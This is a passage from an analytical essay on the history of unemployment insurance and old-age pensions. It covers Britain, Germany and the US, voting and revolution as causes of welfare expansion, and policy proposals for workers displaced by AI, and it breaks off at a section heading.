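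By 1931 the fund owed about £115 million. That August, during a financial crisis, the Labour cabinet split over a 10 percent cut in benefits and resigned. The coalition that replaced it made the cut, and from November people who had used up their insurance had to pass a household means test. The local committees that ran the test, successors to the poor law authorities, could reduce a man's payment because his daughter had a job. Nearly a million people received means-tested payments by early 1932.

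This is probably the closest historical test of unemployment insurance under lasting displacement, because many of the claimants came from coal mining, shipbuilding and cotton, which never regained their prewar size. The results were mixed. Parliament kept paying people for years after their insurance rights had run out, and prices had fallen so far since 1920 that the benefit bought more in 1931, even after the cut, than it had at the start. But the long-term unemployed lost their automatic right to benefit when there were more of them than ever, while people who had been out of work for only a few months kept theirs.

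### Germany's insurance and the tax-financed alternative

Germany replaced its postwar emergency relief with compulsory insurance in 1927. Workers and employers together paid 3 percent of wages, and benefits normally lasted up to 26 weeks. The fund could support about 800,000 people at a time, and an emergency reserve could support another 600,000 for a few months. Unemployment reached six million in early 1932.

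The German coalition government fell in March 1930 because its parties could not agree on how to cover the unemployment insurance fund's deficit. Contributions rose to 6.5 percent of wages within the year, which made labor more expensive during a depression. In 1932 the government cut benefits and introduced a means test after six weeks of benefits. At the start of 1933, insurance supported fewer than a million of the six million registered unemployed. Most of the others depended on means-tested relief or got nothing.

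New Zealand in 1938 and Australia in 1944 instead introduced a flat, means-tested benefit, funded by taxes, for people of working age who could not find work. It required no record of contributions and had no fixed time limit. Australia still has a benefit of this kind. From the 1990s to 2020 its governments raised the main rate only in line with prices. The benefit counts as durable because it survived and kept its purchasing power, but it fell far behind wages.

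### The American tax credit of 1935

In the United States, competition between states was an extra obstacle. A state that taxed its employers to pay for unemployment benefits risked losing business to states that did not, and before 1935 only Wisconsin had a working law. The Social Security Act, which also created the federal pension, removed that risk. It imposed a federal payroll tax on employers with eight or more workers, at a rate that reached 3 percent in 1938. Employers could subtract what they paid into an approved state program, up to 90 percent of the federal tax.

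A firm with a payroll of $100,000 owed $3,000. If its state had a program, the firm could pay up to $2,700 of that into the state's fund and as little as $300 to the federal government. If its state had none, the firm paid the whole $3,000 to the federal government and the state's jobless workers got nothing. Going without a program therefore no longer saved a state's employers money, and by the summer of 1937 every state had one.

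This was very effective at getting laws passed, but it did much less to guarantee good benefits, because employers could claim the credit even if their state paid little. Arkansas and Florida now pay for at most 12 weeks, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30. The maximum weekly benefit is $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state. The federal tax has also shrunk in real terms. It is now 6 percent of only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $420, and the usual credit reduces that to $42. Congress last raised the limit on taxable pay in 1983, and prices have more than tripled since.

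### Why most unemployed Americans receive nothing

States also charge employers different tax rates according to how much their former workers have drawn in benefits, a practice known as experience rating. It is meant to discourage layoffs and to make the firms that cause the most unemployment pay more of its cost. But it also gives employers a reason to resist claims, which they can do by disputing a worker's account of how the job ended, since workers who quit or were fired for misconduct generally cannot collect. Benefits average about $492 a week and last just under 16 weeks on average (US Department of Labor, 2026), or roughly $7,800 per recipient. If a state recovered 60 percent of that through higher taxes on the former employer, the employer would save about $4,700 by getting the claim refused. Firms already paying the maximum rate don't have this incentive, since another claim costs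 them nothing.

At the end of February 2026, 1.85 million people were receiving state unemployment benefits, equal to about 24 percent of the 7.57 million unemployed, according to the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2026), which campaigns for workers' rights. The share for 2024 as a whole was 27 percent, and NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience* reports that it ranged from under 9 percent in Kentucky to nearly 59 percent in Minnesota. In Florida the unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025 while the number of people on benefits fell by about 13 percent.

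Employers' resistance can explain only part of this. The official share counts everyone looking for work, including new graduates and people who quit, most of whom states have never covered. Cramer and Nunn (2026) found in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* that the median state's share stayed between 30 and 40 percent from the 1980s to 2009 and had dropped to 23 percent by 2024. They attribute part of the fall to states cutting the maximum number of weeks of benefits and part to more people being out of work for longer than the maximum. By their estimate, these and other changes reduced the share of the unemployed who were eligible by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, while the share receiving benefits fell by more than 9 points, so the rest of the drop must have other causes. Nearly two thirds of people who had worked in the past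 year and did not apply thought they were not eligible, and others mentioned the trouble of applying.

No legislature has abolished the American program in its nine decades, but in many states it now reaches few of the people it was created for.

### The payments of 2020–21

In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. The amount was roughly the gap between the average benefit and the average wage. Congress chose a flat amount because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's earnings. Low-paid workers therefore gained most. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work.

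Congress also paid for extra weeks of benefits and created a temporary program for people the ordinary system excluded, such as the self-employed and gig workers. The share of the unemployed receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. The share was 90 percent in California but 25 percent in Florida, where benefits ran out sooner. States still decided much about who got the money, even though the federal government could supply it quickly.

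The $600 supplement lapsed on schedule. Congress restored it at $300 at the end of December 2020, but about half the states stopped paying it early, in the summer of 2021. The remaining federal programs ended on 6 September. The self-employed lost their coverage, and the maximum weeks of benefits returned to each state's earlier limit.

So little survived partly because Congress paid for the expansion with federal money and set an end date, so no state had to change its permanent rules or find a lasting source of revenue. This followed the usual pattern, as Congress has temporarily expanded unemployment benefits nine times in response to recessions and crises.

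Another reason the payments did not become permanent was that most of the people who had relied on them had returned to work and had other concerns. Unemployment fell from almost 15 percent in April 2020 to under 5 percent in September 2021. Pensioners, by contrast, can vote to protect their benefits for twenty years. Employers struggling to hire also blamed the payments. Large-scale fraud, especially in the program for the self-employed, weakened the case for making that program permanent.

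Temporary payments sometimes lead to permanent changes. Britain's out-of-work donation led to the permanent extension of unemployment insurance in 1920, though the government then had millions of demobilized soldiers to consider. Obinger and Schmitt (2020) argue in *How war helped facilitate the introduction of unemployment insurance in the West* that war helped many countries introduce such laws. Australia nearly doubled its jobless benefit with a supplement in 2020 and, when it withdrew the supplement in 2021, raised the ordinary rate by A$50 a fortnight. Unlike the US Congress, Australia's parliament could make a small permanent increase by changing one national rate.

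### If the jobs do not come back

In almost every country, unemployment insurance supports people between jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that the American system suits temporary job losses in recessions and was never meant for large structural changes in the labor market. Even in the fairly ordinary year to July 2026, about 36 percent of recipients used up their benefits. In most states, a worker permanently displaced by AI at 45 would get 26 weeks of benefits and then wait more than 20 years for a full pension.

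She would also have to keep looking for work to receive even that. In 2024, according to Cramer and Nunn, 93.7 percent of Americans without a job were not actively looking for one or not available to start. Most were retired, studying or caring for family, but displaced workers who stopped looking would join this group.

Wage-based funding would fail slowly at first, then faster as more people lost work. Suppose contributions from wages fund a benefit of 40 percent of the average wage for everyone out of work. The contribution rate must then equal 40 percent of the ratio of people out of work to people in work. That is about 2 percent of wages when 5 people in 100 are out of work, 10 percent when 20 are, and 40 percent when 50 are. Long before the rate reached 40 percent, the contributions would give employers another reason to replace their remaining workers. If AI raised the wages of those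 who kept their jobs, benefits fixed in dollars would be easier to fund, but recipients would fall further behind everyone else.

Displacement could also come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession, when insurance funds are already under the most strain. Governments usually let the funds borrow during recessions and repay the debt once people return to work. If the lost jobs never return, the funds don't receive the contributions they need to repay it, as the British Treasury found in the 1920s.

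### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Most current American proposals assume that displaced workers will find other jobs. Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants a national minimum benefit and federal wage insurance, wrote in a memo reported by The Hill that "the biggest economic challenge is not permanent job loss. It is disruption." If that is right, better unemployment insurance is a sensible response. The table shows what each scheme would do if many job losses are permanent, with Australia's existing benefit for comparison.

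| Scheme | If the worker never finds another job | Time limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displacement insurance | Pays for a while, with help toward a new career | Depends on past earnings, job prospects and retraining needs | Workers, contractors and firms, with more from heavy users of AI |
| Wage insurance, as in the former US trade program | Pays nothing | Two years | General federal revenue |
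| Senator Wyden's draft law | Pays until the time limit | 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, plus extra during retraining | Payroll taxes, plus a proposed tax on data centers |
| Australia's jobless benefit | Keeps paying, subject to a means test and job-search rules | None | General taxes |

*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, published by AI Frontiers in April 2025, proposes separate insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. Contractors and gig workers would have to join, which would close a large gap in current coverage. Firms would pay according to their use of AI, which would make the fund less dependent on wages but, the article concedes, could discourage smaller firms from adopting the technology. Recipients who earned more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay some of the money, though this would raise little if most recipients never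 found another good job.

The plan's biggest difficulty is deciding whose job AI has taken. American officials faced the same question about imports with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications in more than six years. Congress later relaxed the rules, but the program still did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, while the program covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. It lapsed in 2022. AI would be harder to identify as a cause than imports were, since it can affect almost any occupation. And where firms hire fewer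 young people instead of dismissing workers, as in the ADP payroll data, the people affected have no lost job to base a claim on.

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The trade program had a version for workers over 50 that covered half of the lost pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. They found that eligibility made people 8 to 17 percent more likely to be employed in the first two years and raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000. The program also brought in more revenue than it cost. This is some of the best evidence for any policy of this kind, but all of it concerns people who had jobs to go to, and the effect on employment faded after two years.

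Solon and Gramm object that earlier programs of this kind did little for the people in transition and raised costs for everyone else. A large government-commissioned evaluation in 2012 found that the trade program, which also paid for retraining, had a net social cost of about $54,000 per participant. Hyman's later study came closer to a random comparison by using differences in leniency among the officials who decided cases. It found that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years. It is harder to answer the criticism that so few displaced workers ever entered the program.

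In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes reviving something close to the Ghent system by letting workers choose a union-run unemployment fund instead of their state's. Payroll contributions and federal subsidies would pay for it. The Nordic experience suggests that such funds could lead people to organize in defense of the benefit, as recipients of the 2020–21 payments never did. But the funds would depend largely on wages, and a union's influence on employers comes mostly from members who have jobs.

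The proposal with the most political backing is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft that Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026 with Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two colleagues. It would set minimum standards for state benefits. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, and that workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks while retraining. The 8.5 percent trigger could miss displaced workers who stop looking for a job, since economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected unemployment to stay well below that level even with rapid AI progress.

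Two other parts of the package depart further from the old model. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a companion bill that would tax data center operators to fund help for workers. That revenue would not fall as wages did. The draft also includes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside ordinary insurance. A similar allowance in an earlier bill would have been permanent and covered the self-employed and first-time entrants to the labor force (Senator Bennet's office, 2025). Such an allowance would cover a graduate who cannot find a first job, as long as she kept looking. Blake thought the draft was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate. Democrats have since won control of both houses from January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

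## Votes, revolution and war as causes of expansion, 1880–1950

Between 1880 and 1950, most rich countries gave the vote to nearly all adults, went through two world wars and had at least one serious scare about revolution. In the same decades they passed many of their first national laws on pensions and unemployment. Votes, fear of revolution and war could each explain why people with money and power agreed to pay for people without them, but they often came within a year or two of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Which of them mattered most bears on what happens after AI displaces labor, because people who are no longer needed as soldiers or munitions workers could still vote.

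### Why the rich might extend the vote

If poor voters will tax the rich, it is puzzling that rich rulers ever let the poor vote. Acemoglu and Robinson give the best-known answer in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), arguing that the vote made rulers' promise of future payments to the poor believable.

In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority has no vote. The poor are usually too disorganized to threaten the rich. Occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, they become able to overthrow the rich and take over the economy, although a revolution would destroy part of it. The rich can respond by taxing themselves and giving the poor money. But the poor know that the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed, since whoever holds power each year sets that year's taxes. If the poor have the vote, they set taxes every year, whether or not they could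 revolt, and the model assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back.

Suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people who earn 300. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because above that the rich would move their income out of reach. If the government shares the revenue equally among all 100 people, each poor person ends up with 70 and each rich person with 220. A revolution would destroy half the economy and divide the rest among the poor, who would get 62.5 each. The poor therefore prefer democracy with this tax to revolution, but prefer revolution to staying at 50.

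Whether they would settle for temporary transfers depends on how often they expect to be able to threaten revolution again. Let q be the chance that they can in any later year, and suppose people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. Getting 70 in threatened years and 50 in the others is then worth as much as a steady income of 50 + 20 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)]. This exceeds the 62.5 from a revolution only if q is above about 58 percent.

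| Chance of a threat in any later year | What transfers alone are worth, as a steady income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 66.4 | The rich pay when threatened and keep power |
| 30 percent | 57.4 | The rich may extend the vote or gamble on a transfer, and a revolution is possible |
| 10 percent | 53.8 | The rich extend the vote |

A working class that is always well organized can force the rich to keep paying it even without the vote, so it is less likely to win the vote than one that is dangerous only occasionally.

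In the original paper, the rich always extended the vote when q was below the threshold. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction in 2018, and Acemoglu's lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give the revised result. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time they are dangerous, they may accept a transfer this time, which tempts the rich to wait. But if the rich always waited, the poor would never get the vote and would revolt. When q is in a middle range, from about 12 to 58 percent in the example, neither side can follow a fixed rule, and revolutions sometimes happen.

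In the lectures' model, the rich can also use force, but doing so costs them income. Force is more attractive to them when inequality is greater, because poor voters would then choose higher taxes. In the example with a 10 percent chance of a threat, democracy would cost each rich person 80 every year, so the rich would prefer force even if it cost them their entire income in each year with a threat. The theory therefore explains why rulers gave up power only where they could not count on force to work, as in Germany in late 1918, when army units were in revolt.

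### Evidence from Britain, Germany and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Germany introduced social insurance without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany had the strongest socialist party and labor movement in Europe, so its rulers faced a constant threat of unrest. In Britain, unrest was intermittent. An economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, for example, preceded the 1867 law that raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million.

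The German comparison works better for 1910 than for the 1880s, when Bismarck introduced his insurance laws and the Social Democrats were still a small party. In Britain, the 1832 reform is the difficult case. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, as saying that he wanted to prevent a revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and points out errors in how they present the evidence. The 1832 law also left the poor without the vote, and Parliament cut poor relief two years later. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not make the promise of transfers more credible.

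*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction about frequent and rare threats directly. In 1864 the Russian government created elected local assemblies and set by law the number of peasant seats in each district. Across 365 districts, peasants got a smaller share of seats where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this pattern, and most rival theories predict the opposite.

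However, peasants did not receive the payments that were supposed to replace seats. If frequent unrest forces rulers to keep paying, unrest should have helped rural schooling most in districts without an assembly. Dower and colleagues found that the relationship between unrest and schooling was more negative in those districts. Perhaps officials gave less of everything to the peasants they feared or disliked most, which would explain the pattern in seats without assuming any bargain over future transfers.

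### Revolutions in other countries

To estimate how much the threat of revolution matters, *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) counts revolutions in other countries. Strikes and riots at home are a poor measure because a political crisis can cause both unrest and reform. A revolution in Paris gave a Danish king reason to worry about Copenhagen, but Danish politics had not caused the revolution in Paris.

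Aidt and Jensen studied 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938. After accounting for income, schooling, urbanization and involvement in war, they found that one more revolution abroad raised the share of adults entitled to vote by just under 2 percentage points in the same year. (Before women could vote, the measure covers only men.) In a separate analysis of when countries passed major voting reforms, one more revolution raised the odds of a reform that year by 108 percent, which would take a country's chance of reform from about 4 percent to about 8 percent.

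The estimated long-run effect is about 33 percentage points. It is large because each year's electorate depends heavily on the previous year's, so small increases accumulate. The figure is the effect of one extra revolution in Europe every year, not the lasting effect of a single revolution.

Nearby revolutions had a larger effect than distant ones, which suggests that rulers were reacting to news and not just to a change of mood across the continent. But neighbors also share wars, harvests and trade. Many of the reforms came in 1848–50 and 1918–19, and the second group followed both the Russian Revolution and the First World War. Aidt and Jensen could not fully separate the effect of revolutions from that of other events in Europe in the same year, because most countries were exposed to nearly the same revolutions. The result held when they allowed for differences between two-year periods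 and when they checked it with several indirect methods.

Aidt and Jensen's study also explains the extension of the vote rather than of pensions. They describe the evidence that a wider vote enlarged government as more mixed, citing work on western Europe that casts doubt on a large, immediate effect.

### Norway's reforms of 1917–23

Norwegian men had the vote from 1898 and women from 1913, but the Storting, Norway's parliament, rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen used party documents and parliamentary records to trace how this changed after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917.

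Radicals took control of the Norwegian Labor Party, which in 1919 joined the Comintern, Moscow's international organization of revolutionary parties. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister, Otto Halvorsen, said people were expecting "the hardest of civil wars" and set out who would succeed him if a coup removed the government.

Politicians and employers who had fought social reform began to propose it. Norway's parliament passed the eight-hour day in 1919, and it sometimes rushed such measures through by acclamation. The head of the main employers' federation admitted that his organization would once have done all it could to oppose the eight-hour day. Other laws and proposals dealt with social assistance, profit sharing, workers' participation in management and public ownership of industry.

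The Storting also changed the electoral system so that, from 1921, parties received seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In 1918 Labor had won almost a third of the vote but only 18 of 126 seats, because the old system of single-member districts let the other parties combine against it in a second round. Fredrik Stang, a leading Conservative, described the choice as "between electoral reform or revolution and civil war".

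By 1923, when Labor left the Comintern, the threat had faded, and politicians dropped proposals they had not yet enacted. The Storting did pass an old-age pension law that year, but no government put it into force. Transfers have this weakness in Acemoglu and Robinson's model because the rich have no reason to keep a promise once the danger is over. The new electoral system survived, and it gave workers' parties more power in every later parliament.

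Norway is also hard for the theory to explain. Workers there had voted for two decades without getting the eight-hour day, so the vote alone had not forced the elite to share. The electoral system explains some of this, but many workers also voted for other parties.

Rasmussen and Knutsen then compared countries around the world. They measured the threat of revolution by whether the Comintern had invited a country's parties or unions to take part and whether workers and soldiers had formed revolutionary councils. Countries under greater threat cut working hours by more in the following years, and their industrial workers tended to have better access to unemployment and sickness benefits. The result for working hours held after accounting for economic growth, war, the strength of social democratic parties and permanent differences between countries.

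Working hours were still shorter in these countries at the end of the Cold War. Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute this mainly to the Communist parties founded after 1919, which maintained some threat of revolution. If so, this continuing threat preserved the cuts in hours that a brief threat had first produced, as the model would predict.

The comparison's main weakness is that the Comintern probably invited groups it thought might succeed. An invitation may therefore reflect how strong a country's labor movement already was, as well as how frightened its elite became, and no available measure of party strength is likely to capture the whole difference. The Norwegian records are better evidence of fear because they contain the reasons politicians gave for changing their minds, but a minister trying to persuade reluctant colleagues had some reason to exaggerate the danger.

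### What the world wars added

Obinger and Schmitt link war to the spread of unemployment insurance. They also studied the two world wars in 16 Western countries and concluded that war sped up the adoption of welfare laws more generally. Governments that had sent millions of men to fight had to find them work or an income when they came home, and had to help munitions workers whose factories were closing.

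The dates of the first compulsory unemployment insurance laws partly support their argument. Italy passed one in 1919, Austria in 1920 and Germany in 1927, and all three had fought in the First World War. Among neutral countries, Norway passed one in 1938, and the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland did so only after the Second World War, though some of them subsidized voluntary funds earlier. But Belgium and France, where much of the fighting took place, did not make unemployment insurance compulsory until 1944 and 1958 respectively.

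War can expand benefits in several ways. During the fighting, a government needs people to enlist, accept conscription and keep making shells. To secure their cooperation, it offers concessions such as benefits for soldiers' families and better terms for unions. In Britain, union membership doubled between 1914 and 1920, partly because workers were scarce and the government needed to avoid strikes.

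War also widened the vote. In 1918 Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. In Aidt and Jensen's main analysis, being at war raised the share of people with the vote by about 4 percentage points in the short run. But they found no clear effect of war on the timing of major reforms, so this result is less secure than the one for revolutions.

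Taxation may have had the longest-lasting effect. Britain's standard rate of income tax rose from about 6 percent in 1914 to 30 percent in 1918 and never fell below 20 percent between the wars. Once people were used to paying such rates, governments could finance benefits that would have seemed unaffordable in 1908. Much of the revenue first went to interest on war debt, but the system for collecting it remained.

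British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the increase to democracy, but the period includes the First World War, the most expensive war Britain had fought until then. Without the war, the wider vote might still have raised taxes, but probably by less.

Countries could adopt generous benefits without fighting a war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and in 1946 its parliament voted for a flat pension for the old, with no means test. War may still have influenced that decision, because Sweden could copy its neighbors' ideas and had paid for a large military build-up during the Second World War.

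### Elites who gained from a wider vote

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offered an explanation for why elites would extend the vote without a threat of revolution. When few people can vote, politicians can win elections cheaply by giving favors to a small number of them. When many people can vote, the same money buys each voter very little, so politicians do better by promising something everyone can use, such as clean water or sewers. Members of the elite who want those things and are not receiving favors therefore gain from a larger electorate.

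Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend. It could give 50 swing voters £20 each, which may be worth more to them than a water supply. But if there were 1,000 swing voters, each would get only £1, and they would much prefer a water supply that each valued at £5.

Lizzeri and Persico applied this theory to nineteenth-century Britain, where towns faced cholera and badly needed sanitation. It can explain why local spending on public health grew with the electorate even though poor relief did not. But Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found a U-shaped pattern in public health spending, which counts against the theory for the first widening of the vote. The theory also explains little about cash benefits, because rich people share water and diseases with the poor but do not gain in the same way from someone else's pension.

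In *Democracy by mistake*, Daniel Treisman doubts that elites chose democracy in most cases. He examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice, whether to avoid a revolution or to gain some other benefit, might help explain up to a third. In about two thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and miscalculated, for example by calling an election or starting a war that they lost. Acemoglu and Robinson's corrected model allows for rulers who gamble and lose, but their gamble is calculated. If Treisman is right, many elites never made the bargain the model describes.

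### Democracies and dictatorships spend similar amounts on pensions

Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin raised a more basic objection in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004). They compared countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies and non-democracies with similar incomes and similar shares of old people spent about the same proportion of national income on public pensions. The two groups differed much more in torture, censorship and military spending. By this evidence, a country's pension spending depends mainly on how rich it is and what share of its people are old.

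Their data begin after most of the laws discussed here were passed, so they cannot rule out that votes influenced when a country adopted its first pension. A dictator may also have copied a program that democracies invented, or paid pensions for fear of unrest. Communist governments had large pension systems too, but they owned most of the economy, so their budgets are hard to compare with those of capitalist countries. Still, anyone who thinks elections keep pensions large has to explain why governments without free elections spent so much on them.

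Acemoglu calls the wider evidence on democracy and redistribution mixed. With Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, he found that democracies collect more in taxes, but that any effect on inequality is much smaller and may not exist. The explanations he considers include middle-class voters directing the spending to themselves and the rich replacing lost formal power with lobbying and other informal influence.

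The causes of expansion are also hard to separate in studies of earlier decades, and better statistics would only partly solve this problem. Researchers can separate two causes only if one sometimes occurs without the other. Within a few months in 1918–19, Germany lost a war, had a revolution and gave women the vote, and its employers recognized unions that had been fighting for recognition for decades. Union strength is particularly hard to account for because it was partly a result of the war. A study that holds it constant will understate the war's effect, while a study that leaves it out may credit the war with gains that unions would have won anyway.

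Social spending was still small in 1930, after most of the reforms that followed the First World War. Votes, war and fear of revolution may explain why countries passed these laws when they did, but not why the programs later grew so large.

### Which causes depended on people being needed

War gave ordinary people influence because governments could not fight without soldiers and munitions workers. Strikes worked for a similar reason, since they have force only if the employer needs the work done. The army no longer needed returning soldiers, but governments felt obliged to them and feared what large numbers of trained, unemployed men might do.

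In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor win concessions because they could seize the economy in a revolution, and they would have the same power if the rich had no work for them. Real revolutions depended more on people being needed as workers and soldiers. Russian and German workers organized in factories, and they succeeded largely because soldiers refused to fire on them. A ruler who had not needed those soldiers would have been in a much stronger position.

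People had often won the vote through wars and strikes, but the vote itself did not depend on how useful they were to employers or the army. Two other causes of expansion, the elite's interest in clean water and the growing number of old people, did not depend on usefulness either. In Norway, the pension that the Storting had promised in 1923 came into force in 1937, under a Labor government that had taken office two years earlier with the support of the farmers' party. It went to people over 70 with low incomes. They were of little use to employers or the army, but they could vote, and so could the children who had been supporting them.

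## How old-age pensions came to cover almost everyone, 1862–1972

In 1910, soon after Britain began paying its means-tested pension, the United States was already paying pensions to more than a quarter of its elderly men for their service in the Union forces during the Civil War of 1861–65. That program ended as the veterans and their families died. Social Security, the pension most Americans now expect, began separately in 1935 and took two decades to cover more than four fifths of workers. Sweden and Britain developed near-universal pensions in other ways.

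### Pensions for Union veterans

In 1862 Congress promised pensions to Union soldiers disabled in the war, and to the widows, orphans, and dependent mothers and sisters of those who died. It then widened eligibility in steps (Rockoff, *National Defense, Wars, Armed Forces, and Veterans*). The Arrears Act of 1879 let a veteran collect a lump sum for all the pension payments he had missed since he became disabled. A man granted a pension of $8 a month in 1880 for a wound from 1864 could get about $1,500 at once, which was several years' pay for a laborer. Applications rose steeply as a result.

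The 1890 law dropped the requirement that the disability come from the war. A veteran, rich or poor, qualified if he had 90 days' service, an honorable discharge and any disability that limited his ability to earn a living, unless "vicious habits" had caused it. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered officials to treat age itself as a disability, starting at 62. A 1912 law set monthly pensions ranging from $13 for a man of 62 with the shortest service to $30 for a man of 75 who had served three years. The full British pension was then worth a little over $5 a month, though American wages and prices were higher.

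Spending on veterans rose from about 0.35 percent of national output in the 1870s to over 1 percent in the early 1890s. According to Rockoff, it made up 43 percent of the federal budget in 1893. *The Development of Social Security in America* (DeWitt 2010) puts the share for Civil War pensions alone at 41.5 percent. By 1910, about 28 percent of elderly American men received a Civil War pension, including nearly a third of those in the North, according to *The Politics of American Social Policy, Past and Future* (Skocpol 1996). The average pension replaced about 30 percent of an unskilled laborer's income.

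Skocpol, a political sociologist, attributes this growth mainly to competition between parties. Republicans favored high tariffs, which protected northern manufacturers but brought in more money than the government needed. Spending the surplus on pensions weakened the case for cutting tariffs and won votes in closely contested states. Lawyers who earned fees from pension claims lobbied for more generous rules, and from the mid-1880s so did the main veterans' association, the Grand Army of the Republic. The pensions strengthened the groups that then demanded more of them, an early case of policy feedback.

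### Why the veterans' pension did not become everyone's

Hardly anyone born after 1850 could qualify for a Civil War pension as a veteran. An American aged 30 in 1910 might have a father on the pension rolls but could not expect to join them, so younger voters had much less of a stake in these pensions than they would have had in an ordinary old-age pension. The number of surviving Union veterans fell from 1.83 million in 1865 to 821,000 in 1905. Some married much younger women, so the payments continued for a long time. One widow was still alive in 2003, and the last pension, paid to a veteran's daughter, ended in 2020.

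Reformers such as Isaac Rubinow, an early advocate of social insurance, hoped that as veterans died Congress would spend the money from their pensions on pensions for all old people. Skocpol argues that the way politicians had used the veterans' program prevented this. Many educated Americans saw the program as a corrupt way to buy votes, and around 1900 the country had few professional civil servants whom they trusted to run a similar one. Britain already had such a civil service when it adopted its old-age pension.

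In *The Death of State Autonomy Theory*, the sociologist Domhoff rejects most of this. He thinks the program was too small to have much influence, since at least a fifth of residents over 65 received these pensions in only 16 states. That count includes women, so the program looks smaller than it does in Skocpol's figures for men. He also thinks complaints about corruption were mostly a pretext, and that industrialists and plantation owners blocked general pensions because they did not want to pay for them. In his account, business got its way on all four big proposals of the period. It opposed old-age pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance, which failed, and supported compensation for workplace injuries, which passed.

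Skocpol's own estimate supports Domhoff's point about corruption. She estimated that some thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of the nearly one million pensioners in 1910 were bogus, which is at most a few percent (reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions*). But Domhoff's comparison of the four proposals does not settle the dispute, because Skocpol's theory predicts the same results. Injury compensation made employers buy insurance and required little public money, so people who didn't trust politicians with money could support it too.

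Some opponents of pensions had no obvious business motive. Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who was then fighting the large insurance companies, also opposed public insurance because he thought the government was managing its existing duties badly. Voters in eight Massachusetts towns and districts endorsed old-age pensions by nearly four to one in the 1910s, but the state did not adopt them until 1930. Distrust of government and employers' interests probably both contributed to the delay.

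The South had another reason to oppose extending the program. Southerners paid federal tariffs, but Confederate veterans received no federal pensions. Southern states paid them about a tenth as much per veteran as the federal government spent on Union veterans.

### The Townsend movement and the law of 1935

By 1935, 30 states had means-tested old-age pensions, but only about 3 percent of the elderly received one, and the average pension was $19.50 a month. Fewer than a tenth of workers had a private pension plan, and the Depression had wiped out many people's savings.

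Francis Townsend, an elderly California doctor, proposed that the federal government pay $200 a month to every American aged 60 or over who stopped working and spent the money within the month. The average income of working Americans was about $100 a month. Even if only ten million people had claimed, the plan would have cost $24 billion a year, about a third of GDP. Old people formed Townsend clubs across the country to campaign for the plan.

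Roosevelt told Frances Perkins, his labor secretary, that "Congress can't stand the pressure of the Townsend Plan" without a real insurance system. This suggests that the Townsend clubs helped to get a pension law through, but they had much less influence on its design. Townsend's followers wanted money immediately, and the new federal pension would not pay a monthly benefit until 1942. The part of the Social Security Act that helped them was federal funding for the states' means-tested pensions, which interested most members of Congress more than the federal pension did.

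The federal pension was social insurance. From 1937, workers and their employers each paid 1 percent of the first $3,000 of the worker's annual wages, and workers could claim from age 65 if they had stopped working. Roosevelt insisted that these payroll taxes cover the whole cost because he thought access to general tax revenue would let legislators spend without limit.

### The exclusion of farm and domestic workers

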